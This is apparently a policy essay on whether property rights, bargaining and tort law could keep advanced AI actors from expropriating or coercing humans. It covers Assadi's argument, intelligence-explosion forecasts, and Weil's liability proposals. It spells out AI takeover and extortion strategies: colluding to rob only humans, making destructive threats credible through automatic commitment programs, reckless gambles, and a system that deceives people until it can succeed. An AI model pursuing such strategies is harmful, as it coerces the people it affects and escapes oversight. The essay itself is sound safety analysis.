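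Assadi's evidence that abandoning property rights is harmful comes from Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the combined population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. A civil war caused some of this decline. The Bolsheviks were also taking from the people who grew the food, who could respond by growing less. Secure property encourages people to work and invest, but people who produce nothing can't respond to losing it by working less, a difficulty Filan raised in the interview.

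### Who would be next?

Assadi replied by imagining three kinds of AI above humans: weak A AIs, better B AIs and excellent C AIs. The A AIs still have jobs, but one day they too will be obsolete and will depend on their savings. If AIs have already established that those who are no longer useful may lose everything, the A AIs will be the next to lose what they own. Filan wondered whether AIs could avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi thought that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too, and that even a perfect engineer could lose its job when fashions changed.

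The strongest AIs might have no reason to fear for their own property. Filan imagined a world where they do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike or refuse to work for the same wages if they saw humans lose everything. Suppose the strongest AIs pay the weaker ones 40 a year, and the weaker ones would demand 10% more after seeing humans robbed. Taking human property would then cost the strongest AIs 4 a year in extra wages, which would deter them if the property brought in 3 a year but not if it brought in 10. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could also destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so AIs that were about to lose everything could blow up their own data centre to leave nothing to steal.

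The fear could also end if some generation of AIs learned to build successors that reliably shared its goals. That generation could retire safely among them, whatever it had done to people. The argument therefore works only while AIs have trouble controlling their successors.

Filan also asked why the same reasoning doesn't stop people from killing pigs, since people may soon have more powerful successors too. Assadi said that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them, while AIs will certainly know that better AIs are coming. He added that animals don't reciprocate, because they kill each other and sometimes kill people. Filan observed that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who think about powerful successors all the time. This is a small piece of evidence against the argument, but it is about the only test anyone can run today.

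Even if every AI actor wants the norm to survive, each may want to break it once. Suppose one of ten AI actors can steal a human estate worth 5, and the theft makes property less secure in a way that costs each of the ten 2. The thief gains 5 − 2 = 3, while the other nine lose a total of 18. Damage to the norm is an externality, like the plant's waste. Assadi thinks AIs might police each other for this reason, but each would rather leave the policing to the others. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and that the first seizure could set off more. With 200 independent AI actors, the chance that at least one seizes human property is 63%.

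AIs that own nothing also gain little from the norm, so Assadi wants AIs to have property rights, which would give them something to lose in a revolt. He thinks this would also give companies a better reason to align their AIs, because a company could recover its training costs only if the AI chose to hand over some of its wages. Companies already have some reason to avoid a revolt, but a revolt would endanger everyone else too. In the AXRP interview, he recalls that after Nat Turner's slave rebellion, someone in Virginia compared slavery to running a tiger farm, which might profit the owner but would endanger the neighbours.

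Filan asked whether this was secretly a proposal to pause AI, since few companies would pay to train a worker that could keep all its pay. Assadi called it a pause that takes effect only if alignment is hard. He accepted that people wouldn't need the protection of property rights if they could always make AIs hand over their wages, but he expects AI values to drift.

### One AI that needs nobody else

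Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon the existing system if they would gain more from another focal point than they would lose by switching. He considers three alternatives: property rights for a single dominant AI, for the AIs best at coordinating, and for all AIs but no humans.

A single AI that surpassed everyone else combined would have no coordination problem, so it could rob people without worrying about what others would learn from the theft. Assadi thinks such an AI would probably require a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself through better algorithms without new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) model this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

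Suppose AIs do all the research, and doubling their efficiency doubles the rate of research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, this factor is about 0.71, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months, and infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

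Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But recent progress also relied on more chips and more data. In a software explosion, the number of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to generate their own data, which works for chess but not for geography. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%. Without one, he expects AIs to join the economy gradually, because their skills are so uneven. When he last edited the essay, in January 2026, they could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book flights. AIs have improved a lot since then, but his point holds if they still depend on people for some things for a long time.

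Several later estimates are much higher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI research using data on recent progress, and an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports forecasts by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports a forecast by Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption.

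| Forecaster | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Assadi | 5–10% | Software intelligence explosion |
| Tadepalli | 49% of simulations | Software intelligence explosion |
| Erdil | About 20% | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% | The same |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down |

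These figures aren't directly comparable, because the last three have deadlines and don't specify that the number of chips stays fixed. The mechanism is also disputed. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that a lack of data wouldn't stop an explosion, which contradicts one of Assadi's main reasons for his low figure. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that infinitely many doublings in a finite time are harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes, from better AI to still better AI, would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, cites an argument by the writer Ramez Naam that no explosion is imminent.

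An explosion wouldn't necessarily leave one AI in charge, since several companies might have explosions at about the same time. Assadi told Filan that many AIs improving very quickly would be less dangerous than one, though worse than gradual progress. He separately estimated the risk of human extinction or slavery if AIs get property rights, also at 5–10%, and thought it might be twice as high if they don't. A large part of that risk comes from a single runaway AI. Anyone who finds Tadepalli's figure more plausible than Assadi's should probably expect property rights to protect people less than Assadi does.

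### AIs that coordinate better than people

Property rights solve coordination problems, so AIs that had no such problems wouldn't need them. Assadi argues that AIs could still face these problems, because even perfectly rational parties can hide information from each other and break promises. AIs might share their code to prove their intentions, but neural networks are hard to read, even for the AIs themselves. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one side could hide a back door in it.

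AIs might still coordinate much better than people do. Assadi points out that Amazon uses legal and software systems that a man selling ice cream on the beach couldn't understand, but it doesn't take his cart. Katja Grace has argued that the reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes.

Filan thought AIs might make a leap in coordination as large as the invention of language. For example, an AI might simulate a potential business partner a thousand times to see whether they would commit fraud. Assadi thought that people might learn to do this too, and that any AIs left behind by the leap would again fear that their property would be taken next. He also stressed that Amazon and the ice cream seller belong to the same property system. But courts stronger than Amazon enforce that system and would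 punish Amazon for taking the cart. The comparison doesn't show what Amazon would do if only other companies like it could stop it.

### A line around human beings

AIs could also agree to rob only humans, which *Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies as the main danger. If a clear boundary separates the victims from everyone else, AIs can expect other AIs to take their side, and none has to organise a risky plot. The boundary also reassures the AIs afterwards, because robbing humans looks like a special case that needn't lead to robbing older AIs.

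Assadi replies that the world contains many natural divisions, and most of them don't lead to war. He sees no reason for AIs to unite against humans instead of forming mixed alliances. He thinks slavery would make a split between AIs and humans more likely, and cites the massacre of French residents that Haiti's first ruler ordered in 1804, after a slave revolution. Giving AIs rights would remove that grievance.

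In sixteenth-century England, the Crown seized the property of one group while the country's wider system of property survived. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their land. In 1547 Parliament also dissolved the chantries, which paid priests to pray for the dead. But the seizures were largely confined to Church property, and landowners who had bought monastery land kept it even under Henry's Catholic daughter Mary. AIs planning to seize human property could likewise tell themselves that the next victims would also be human.

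*Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends blurring the boundary between humans and AIs with many kinds of robots and human–robot combinations, and warns against giving the two groups different laws. The American statutes that deny personhood to all AI systems make exactly this legal distinction. Salib and Goldstein's plan to give AIs some rights and withhold others would also make it, but less sharply.

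### The Cherokees, the Tasmanians and other conquered peoples

Stronger societies have often taken weaker ones' property, but Assadi argues that they rarely took everything. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands. In the AXRP interview he adds that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and that the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. But Spain found the Aztec royals useful for running Mexico, and the Mongols wanted taxes from Chinese farmers. These conquerors spared people who were useful to them, which supports Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade more than it supports a norm that would protect owners who had nothing to offer.

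In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then give up most of the rest in a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokees did adopt modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. Andrew Jackson nevertheless broke the agreements, and the US government removed the Cherokees to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was irrational, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and fought harder.

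The wars that followed partly support him. The Seminoles of Florida resisted removal for seven years, which cost the United States tens of millions of dollars. But most of the people who gained from removal did not pay for it. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, while the federal government fought the wars. White Americans also didn't conclude that their own titles were worthless, because they could see that the government was robbing a different group.

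Sharing a legal system protected the Cherokees only as long as those with power were willing to enforce it. They had done much of what Assadi recommends for humans and AIs. They had joined their neighbours' economy, signed treaties with the government and written a constitution. In 1832 they won a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and thousands of Cherokees died during their forced removal.

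Assadi thinks Tasmania is the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited the expropriators. In his account, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. After years of scattered killing, the colonists moved the few survivors to a penal settlement, where most died. He thinks the technology gap was unusually large and that the two societies had never shared a property system, whereas humans and AIs could share one from the start.

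Negotiation was probably possible. The survivors went to Flinders Island after talks with a government agent, George Augustus Robinson. In 1846 some of them petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had made an agreement with the governor and kept their side of it. If they were right, the colonists could have honoured a bargain and chose not to. AIs might also break a bargain that people couldn't enforce.

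Even Jefferson's policy would have taken most of the Cherokees' land. Assadi told Filan that the policy was economically rational, though not necessarily just. He accepts that people might one day fight AIs and lose part of what they own, but he mainly argues that AIs wouldn't take everything.

### Taxes and votes

AIs could also remove human wealth without breaking any law. In 2009 Hanson noted a version of this danger, that a large number of immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which its citizens prosper. A vote makes looting easier to organise because everyone knows when to change sides. Sweden's overnight switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 went smoothly for the same reason, since the government had told everyone the hour.

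AIs' fear that their own property could be taken next protects people only against rules that could one day hurt AIs. A tax may fall only on humans without naming them. Suppose a country taxes all inheritances at 40%. People die and AIs may not, so only human fortunes would be taxed. After five generations, a family that otherwise kept pace with the economy would have 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of its original share. No AI actor would have to fear this tax, even if it became obsolete. AIs would have reason to fear a tax on owners who do no work, because retired AIs would have to pay it too.

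Taxes also needn't destroy trust in property. Assadi himself describes property in the Nordic countries as extremely secure, and their taxes are among the highest in the world. Investors there know the rules in advance and keep enough of their gains to go on investing. AIs running an economy could probably tax people steadily for a century, and have courts enforce every payment, without causing anything like the collapse in Soviet Russia.

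### Secure title to a poisoned river

A norm against theft need not forbid pollution. In the 1870s a coal company in Scranton, Pennsylvania, drained water from its mine into a stream that the Sanderson family used for their house and fish pond. The water became unusable, and the family sued. In 1886 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the company owed them nothing, because their inconvenience had to give way to the needs of the region's main industry. The Sandersons still owned their land, and the state still recognized private property.

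AI actors might agree on a similar rule. Each would want secure title to its machines and land, so it would defend titles in general, including the town's. But if the plant's waste makes people ill without damaging machines, no AI actor has to fear suffering the same harm. AIs might object to satellite debris or power failures, which would also damage their own property. They would have much less reason to object to undrinkable water or to air with too little oxygen for people to breathe. Less oxygen might even benefit them, because metal would rust more slowly.

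Hanson did consider mild spillovers, such as newcomers crowding people's favorite hiking trails, but thought these would usually matter less than peace and productivity. This seems reasonable for immigrants, who need the same air and water as everyone else, but AIs don't need either and could build far more than immigrants do.

A strong norm of respecting property can even protect the polluter. In 1921 Pennsylvania banned coal mining that made houses sink. A coal company had sold the land under some of those houses but kept the right to mine beneath them, and in 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law had taken the company's property without compensation. If the AI actor upstream owns a right to discharge waste, AIs that fear for their own property may defend that right as firmly as they defend the town's title to the riverbank. The town would keep its land but would have to pay the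 plant at least 60 a year to make the water safe to drink.

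## Does a right to cause harm invite threats?

An AI actor with a secure right to discharge waste could charge the town for holding back waste it would otherwise have no reason to produce. In the original example, the plant polluted because running clean cost it 60 a year. Suppose new machinery produces no waste. The AI actor still holds the right to discharge, and for 10 a year it could buy chemicals and pour them into the river. It gains nothing from a dirty river, but the town would lose 150, so the AI actor offers not to pollute in return for a fee.

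If the town believes the threat, it will pay up to 150. Without an agreement, the plant would lose 10 and the town 150, so an agreement saves them 160 in total. If they split this evenly, each side gains 80, so the town pays 70.

| | Waste is a by-product | Waste is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's gain from polluting | 60 | −10 |
| Harm to the town | 150 | 150 |
| River if the town has no money | Polluted | Clean |
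| Payment with an even split | 105 | 70 |
| Joint gain from being able to bargain | 90 | 0 |

A plant that saves 60 by polluting will pollute even if the town can't pay it to stop, while a plant that only wants the fee will leave such a town alone. Bargaining cleans the river in the first case. In the second, it only moves 70 from the town to the plant, because the river would have stayed clean if nobody could bargain. Real cases could mix the two. For example, a plant that would normally do 50 of harm might threaten to do 150 to raise its price.

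### A magnificent business prospect

Economists noticed the problem soon after Coase's article appeared. Medema (2020) recounts that Stanislaw Wellisz joked in 1964 that Coase's analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects", because people could profit from anything that annoyed someone else enough. In 1970 Jerome Rothenberg predicted a lucrative industry selling protection from harm. G. A. Mumey and several other economists made the same objection in 1971.

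A right to pollute can invite threats even from people who have no factory. Schlicht (1996), in *Exploiting the Coase Mechanism*, imagined an entrepreneur who proposes a smoky factory in a residential district, with no intention of building it, and collects a payment from the neighbours for dropping the plan. The plan has to look profitable, or the neighbours won't believe it. Others could do the same for every available plot, and the payments could add up to more than the whole site is worth. An AI actor could draft large numbers of such plans quickly.

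Coase's defenders replied that extortion changes who has the money but not what happens to the river. This is true in the table, where the water is clean either way, but not once people spend resources on threats. If the AI actor has to build a pipe for 30 before the town will believe its threat, it still makes a profit of 40, but the 30 is wasted. Coase had seen this difficulty and, in a 1959 footnote, excluded spending "solely to establish a claim". He left the exclusion out of the 1960 article, and Medema calls the omission a mystery. Some defenders argue that such spending can't arise if transaction costs are zero. *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’* (Medema 2014), a separate history of the dispute, concludes that economists reached different verdicts because they built different assumptions into their models.

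In replies to critics in the early 1970s, Harold Demsetz offered a more practical defence. He expected competition between extortionists to drive the price of extortion to zero, so that extortion would be a problem only where someone had a monopoly. Competition helps people who can go elsewhere. If the townspeople could move to an equally good river for 20, no plant could charge them more than 20. But competition wouldn't protect them from a threat to the whole atmosphere, because they couldn't move away from it.

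Several threateners can also be worse than one if each can harm the same victim. Schlicht's *The Coase Mechanism and the Iteration Argument* (2017) gives an example with three potential polluters who all have the right to start polluting.

| Order of starting | Polluter's profit | Harm to the community |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 15 |
| Second | 5 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 17 | 22 |

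Everyone could gain from a deal that kept all three potential polluters out, because the harm exceeds their profits. But any of them could be the first to start and earn 10, so the community has to offer each of them more than 10. Avoiding 22 of harm would then cost over 30, so the community doesn't pay and the pollution goes ahead. A single agreement with all three could work at a price between 17 and 22, but each would have reason to hold out for more. An AI actor that can copy itself could turn one potential polluter into three or many more.

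### Giving the right to the victim

In Schlicht's example, if polluters need the community's permission, the first would have to pay at least 15 for the chance to earn 10, so none of them starts. In the river example, a town with the right to clean water can ignore the AI actor's offer and call the police if chemicals appear.

Medema points out that victims with rights can make threats too. Someone can threaten to move next to a source of harm, which would increase the damages its owner owes, unless they are paid to stay away. For example, an AI actor could plan a laboratory full of delicate instruments beside a railway that people own, then offer to build it elsewhere for a fee. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the railway would lose money, whereas the town with the poisoned river would lose its drinking water. A court can also reduce the problem by refusing to compensate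 newcomers for vibration that was there before they arrived.

Medema thinks a better defence of the theorem is that rights leave no room for extortion when they are fully specified and held by a fixed group of owners. A permit to emit 100 tons from one named plant, for instance, doesn't let its owner threaten to emit 1,000 tons or let an outsider threaten to emit anything. The owner could still demand money for not using the 100 tons, so the size of the permit matters a lot.

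The law could instead allow waste that comes from production and forbid waste meant to hurt. English judges have disagreed about whether motive should count. In the 1890s Edward Pickles began draining water from under his land that would otherwise have reached Bradford's waterworks. The city argued that he wanted to force it to buy him out. The House of Lords ruled in 1895 that he could drain the water whatever his motive. But in 1936 a judge stopped a landowner from having guns fired on his own land to disturb a neighbour's silver foxes in the breeding season, largely because the landowner meant to do harm.

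An AI actor could get around a rule about motives by giving itself a real reason to pollute. Suppose it replaces its clean machinery with a dirty model that saves it 1 a year. The waste is now a by-product, and an even split brings the AI actor 75.5, more than the 70 it could get from an open threat. An AI actor able to edit its own goals might even make itself want a dirty river.

Threats are easier to make when negotiating takes little time or money. Medema notes that free communication could even make agreement less likely, because people can use it to make threats as easily as offers. AI agents could make it worthwhile to extort sums too small for a person to bother with.

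### Threatening what only the other side needs

Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* includes several cases in which people can't copy an AI's strategy. In one, an AI threatens to destroy the ecosystems that people depend on for air, food and water. The AI may not need those ecosystems, but people who made the same threat would be threatening themselves.

Christiano also notes that AIs depend on fragile infrastructure. Chip factories, power lines and cooling systems are easy to damage and slow to replace. People could therefore answer a threat to the air with a threat to the electricity supply, and they would have one advantage, since humans lived without electricity until the nineteenth century. Their threat would be less effective once AI actors had built power stations that people couldn't reach.

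In another of Christiano's cases, a group with 1% of all resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If it carried out the threat, it would lose its 1% and everyone else would lose their 99%. Many models of bargaining start from what each side would have without an agreement and then divide the gain. Here both sides would have nothing without an agreement, so an even split raises the group's share from 1% to 50%.

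The majority can't undo this by making the same threat, because it would be risking 99 to gain 1. Both sides would also still have nothing without an agreement, so an even split would still give the small group 50. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, study in general terms how a bargain changes when the parties can destroy the outcomes they are bargaining over.

Christiano calls the wider problem value-sensitive bargaining, because the result depends on what each side wants as well as on what it owns. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units of resources. People regard destruction as 100 units worse than owning nothing, since they would also die, while the AI actor cares only about its property. Together, the two sides gain 200 by agreeing instead of facing destruction. An even split of that gain gives the AI actor all the resources and leaves people alive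 with nothing. Nobody has to accept an even split, but the example shows how caring more about survival can weaken a side's bargaining position.

### Making a terrible threat believable

A threat to destroy everything is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be against the AI actor's own interest. Once its demand had failed, it would rather keep its 1% than lose it.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling distinguishes two ways to fool the other side. A buyer can lie about the facts, such as his income. Or, even if both sides know that he would pay up to $20,000 for a house, he can insist that he won't pay more than $16,000. Schelling's buyer makes this believable by worsening one of his own options. He signs a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the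 sale.

People find it hard to commit to something as drastic as destroying the world, but advanced AIs might manage it, if the Center on Long-Term Risk is right about their ability to commit. An AI actor might, for example, hand the decision to a simple program that poisons the river unless a payment arrives, and let the town read the code. This would make the threat credible through the same openness that could help an AI actor prove its peaceful intentions.

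The AI actor could also threaten to run a small risk of destroying everything. If the risk were 1%, the AI actor would lose 0.01 on average and everyone else combined would lose 0.99. People might well pay 0.5 to avoid it, which would increase the AI actor's holding by half. This threat is much easier to believe than a threat of certain ruin, and the AI actor can repeat it.

Recklessness, which is also on Christiano's list, can have the same effect without any threat. Suppose an AI actor with 1% of resources can run an experiment that will raise its holding from 1 to 1.5 if it goes well and destroy everything if it goes badly. If the AI actor cares only about the average result, it will accept any chance of disaster below one in three. At a 5% chance, it gains 0.425 on average and everyone else loses 4.95. The majority can't gain much by being equally reckless, because it already owns nearly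 everything that an accident would destroy.

This is an ordinary externality, and paying the AI actor 0.5 to cancel the experiment would be a good bargain for people. But the payment would reward any other AI actor that announced a dangerous experiment, including one that never planned to run it. People would have to tell a reckless AI actor from one that was pretending.

### When refusing to pay works

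If a town never pays, nobody has a reason to threaten it for money. The AI actor in the first example would lose 10 by polluting and get nothing in return, so it does better not to pollute if it knows the town will refuse.

The less a threat costs to carry out, the more consistently the town must refuse to pay if threats are to be unprofitable. Suppose the AI actor demands 70 and, whenever the town refuses, spends the 10 on pollution so that its next threat will be believable. The actor makes a profit if the town pays more than one time in eight. If polluting costs only 1, the actor makes a profit if the town pays more than one time in 71.

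Refusing to pay can be expensive before it works. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, paying 70 every year forever costs the town 700 in today's terms. Refusing costs it 150 for each year the AI actor keeps polluting, which, discounted the same way, comes to 614 over five years and 703 over six. Refusal is therefore cheaper if the AI actor gives up within five years. It has reason to give up, since it spends 10 a year on polluting and gets nothing in return, but it may carry on if a dozen other towns are watching to see whether the threat works.

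Paying can invite larger demands. The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle records English payments to Viking armies that grew from 10,000 pounds in 991 to 48,000 in 1012. But it isn't clear that refusing would have helped the English much, because the Vikings could also profit by plundering. A policy of refusal deters only those who would lose by carrying out the threat. If the plant really saves 60 by polluting, a town that mistakes it for an extortionist and refuses to pay 105 will suffer 150 of harm.

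A policy of refusal works best if the AI actor learns of it before committing itself. The town could copy Schelling's buyer by passing a law that fines any official who pays for protection. But if the AI actor has already installed its automatic program, the law won't save the river this year, though it may discourage the next AI actor. If each side commits itself without knowing that the other has done so, the poison goes into the river and neither side gains.

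The town can also refuse unfair demands some of the time. Suppose the plant saves 60 by polluting and the town thinks 105 is a fair price for stopping, which would give the plant a profit of 45. If the plant demands 140 instead, it would make a profit of 80. But if the town accepts such demands only 55% of the time, the plant's expected profit from demanding 140 is 44, so it does slightly better by asking for 105. When the waste is purely a threat, the fair price is zero, and under the same rule the town never pays. But honest people disagree about what is fair. If the plant sincerely believes 140 is fair, it will keep asking for it, and the river will stay dirty 45% of the time.

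Instead of making a demand, an AI actor might repeatedly discharge small amounts that the town can barely detect. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a party that claims resources and a responder that sees the claim imperfectly and decides whether to contest it. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though each side knows what the other wants, and noisier monitoring makes it more likely. When the game repeats, the responder can deter aggressive claims if both sides see the same signal of what the claimant did, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. The town should therefore probably publish its water readings, as long as the AI actor can't tamper with the sensors.

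None of this helps much if the first refusal could be fatal. A town can put up with a dirty river for a few years while it builds a reputation for refusing to pay, but humanity couldn't do the same against an AI actor able to remove the oxygen from the air. Humanity would have to convince the AI actor in advance that nobody would ever pay, and eight billion people with almost two hundred governments would find that hard to promise.

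### Destroying what the winner wants

People could also threaten to destroy their own resources if they lose. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attack destroys some of what the attacker hopes to seize, and people could deliberately increase that share, for example by fitting explosives to data centres and chip factories.

In the earlier example of a fight that destroys 20% of all resources, people facing an AI actor that was certain to win could keep at most 20% in a peaceful deal. If they could reliably wreck half of the remaining 80% after their defeat, the AI actor could expect only 40% from fighting, and people could keep up to 60% in a deal. Few other ways to restrain an AI actor work when it is sure of victory.

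Switzerland prepared something similar in the Second World War. Germany and Italy sent freight through its Alpine railway tunnels, and the Swiss army planned to blow up the tunnels if either country invaded. Historians disagree about how much the plans deterred Germany, since it had other reasons not to invade.

The threat has to concern things the AI actor wants, so threatening to burn crops would achieve nothing. It also has to remain believable after a defeat, when the survivors might need the power stations themselves and might hope for mercy if they surrendered. An automatic trigger would remove that doubt, but it could go off by accident, or the AI actor could disable it before attacking.

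A credible threat of retaliation could also make an attack worse. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side has reason to disable the other permanently, because anything less risks a devastating counterattack. An AI actor that might otherwise have seized a single power station would have to strike at everyone who could reach the explosives. Whoever controlled the trigger, whether a government, a terrorist or an AI that had stolen the codes, could also use it to demand half of everything.

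## What could protect people from harms too large to compensate?

Threats of destruction are a dangerous way to restrain an AI actor, but the law offers other substitutes for bargaining. It usually makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, so that running clean for 60 is cheaper for the plant than paying the town 150.

Bargaining and property rights work as a remedy only if money can make up for the harm. A town with a poisoned river can buy water from the next valley, but no payment would help people if the whole world's air became unbreathable. A large enough catastrophe would also leave no court to hear the case, so nobody could enforce a peace contract between humans and AIs. Well before harms reached that size, the party responsible would run out of money to pay for them.

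### An owner with too little to lose

Lawyers call an owner judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this changes how the owner behaves before any accident. An owner with $30,000 treats an accident that costs other people $100,000 the same as one that costs them $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has.

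Suppose an AI actor owns assets worth 10, and its plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do 1,000 of harm. A safety valve costing 5 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is 2% of 1,000, or 20 a year, so the valve is well worth its price. But the AI actor can lose at most 10, so its own expected loss without the valve is only 2% of 10, or 0.2 a year, and it doesn't buy the valve. It would need to own more than 250 before it could expect the valve to save it money.

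Judgment-proof owners also take up activities that nobody should. If no valve existed and the plant earned 3 a year, its expected harm of 20 would exceed its earnings. The AI actor would still run it, because it would expect to keep 2.8 of the 3.

The problem is less severe under negligence, where an owner pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose the valve only halves the risk, to 1%. It still costs 5 and prevents 10 in expected harm. Under strict liability, buying it saves the owner 1% of its assets on average, so only an owner with more than 500 will buy it. Under negligence, buying it counts as reasonable care and frees the owner from liability. That saves 2% of its assets on average, so any owner with more than 250 will buy it. But a court has to decide what reasonable care would be, which might be hard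 for machinery that an AI actor designed.

An AI actor can make itself judgment-proof by dividing a plant among entities with few assets. Even an owner of 1% of the world's resources could never pay for damage to the other 99%.

### Consent, compensation or a ban

The law has to decide how to protect a right as well as who holds it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) compares three kinds of protection. Under a property rule, others can take the right only by paying a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can infringe it without consent if they pay damages that a court sets. If the right is inalienable, the holder can't sell it, which effectively bans the activity even when both sides would agree to it.

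Liability rules avoid the holdout problem. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that would pay $10 million for a park on land whose 1,000 owners value it at $8 million in total. Holdouts could prevent the sale, but the town could still build the park if it could take the land at a price set by officials. Similarly, a plant that would have to spend 200 to avoid 150 of harm could pay the residents 150 without first getting a thousand people to agree.

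The drawback of a liability rule is that the owner can't refuse. Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law doesn't just charge thieves for what they steal. A court can only estimate what a thing is worth to its owner, so a thief's willingness to pay that estimate doesn't show that the thief values it more than the owner does. The law therefore also punishes thieves, to stop people from turning every property rule into a liability rule. The right to refuse matters a lot when the other side is very rich. If courts valued every house in a town at 300, an AI actor could take the whole town at that price, including the homes of people who wouldn't have sold for 1,000.

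Bans make the most sense when a deal would harm outsiders and nobody can put an acceptable price on the harm. A town might agree to let an AI actor release a new microbe into its river, but the microbe could spread to people who never agreed. Calabresi and Melamed mention future generations, who may inherit damage they can't reverse.

| Spillover from an AI actor | Protection that suits it | Reason |
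|---|---|---|
| Noise or shade that affects one neighbour | Property rule | The two can bargain, and the neighbour can refuse |
| Deliberate seizure of land or machines | Property rule, with punishment | The AI actor could have asked first |
| Repairable pollution that affects thousands | Liability rule | Holdouts would block a deal, and money can make up for the harm |
| Small accidents with unpredictable victims | Liability rule | Nobody knows whose consent to seek |
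| Irreversible or worldwide harm | Ban | Nobody can consent for everyone or compensate them later |

Calabresi and Melamed also describe a less familiar rule, under which the victims may stop the pollution but must compensate the polluter for its losses. The town would then pay the plant 60, instead of whatever price between 60 and 150 a skilled AI negotiator could get. The rule would also make the threats in the previous section much less profitable. An AI actor that pours chemicals into the river only to extract a fee loses nothing by stopping, so the court would award it nothing. But the court has to discover the AI actor's true costs, and the AI actor gains by exaggerating them.

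A narrower ban could forbid anyone to run the plant without the valve, rather than close it. This rule works no matter how poor the owner is, but Shavell points out that the regulator has to know which precautions to require. The rule also doesn't charge the owner for any risk that remains.

### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) considers treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then be strictly liable, as people who keep tigers already are. If an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. American courts usually award punitive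 damages only for malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement.

Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers. It manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Compensating them wouldn't be enough, because the incident shows that the developer released a system that deceives people to reach its goals. A more cautious system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage.

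For the developer to take full account of the risk, the extra damages for each near miss should equal the harm from a catastrophe divided by the number of near misses per catastrophe. A catastrophe that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm at $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the extra damages should be $10 billion for each one. With only 10, they should be $1 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any company.

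Weil uses the same two ratios to show the limits of the idea. The insurance available to a developer is a rough guide to what it could pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that any one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Largest catastrophe that awards of $20 billion could cover | Equivalent in deaths |
|---|---|---|
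| 10 | $200 billion | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | $20 trillion | 2 million |
| 4 million | $80 quadrillion | 8 billion |

Nobody should expect four million near misses before human extinction. A cunning AI actor might cause none, because it would behave well until it was sure of succeeding. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, a regulator may have to approve AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

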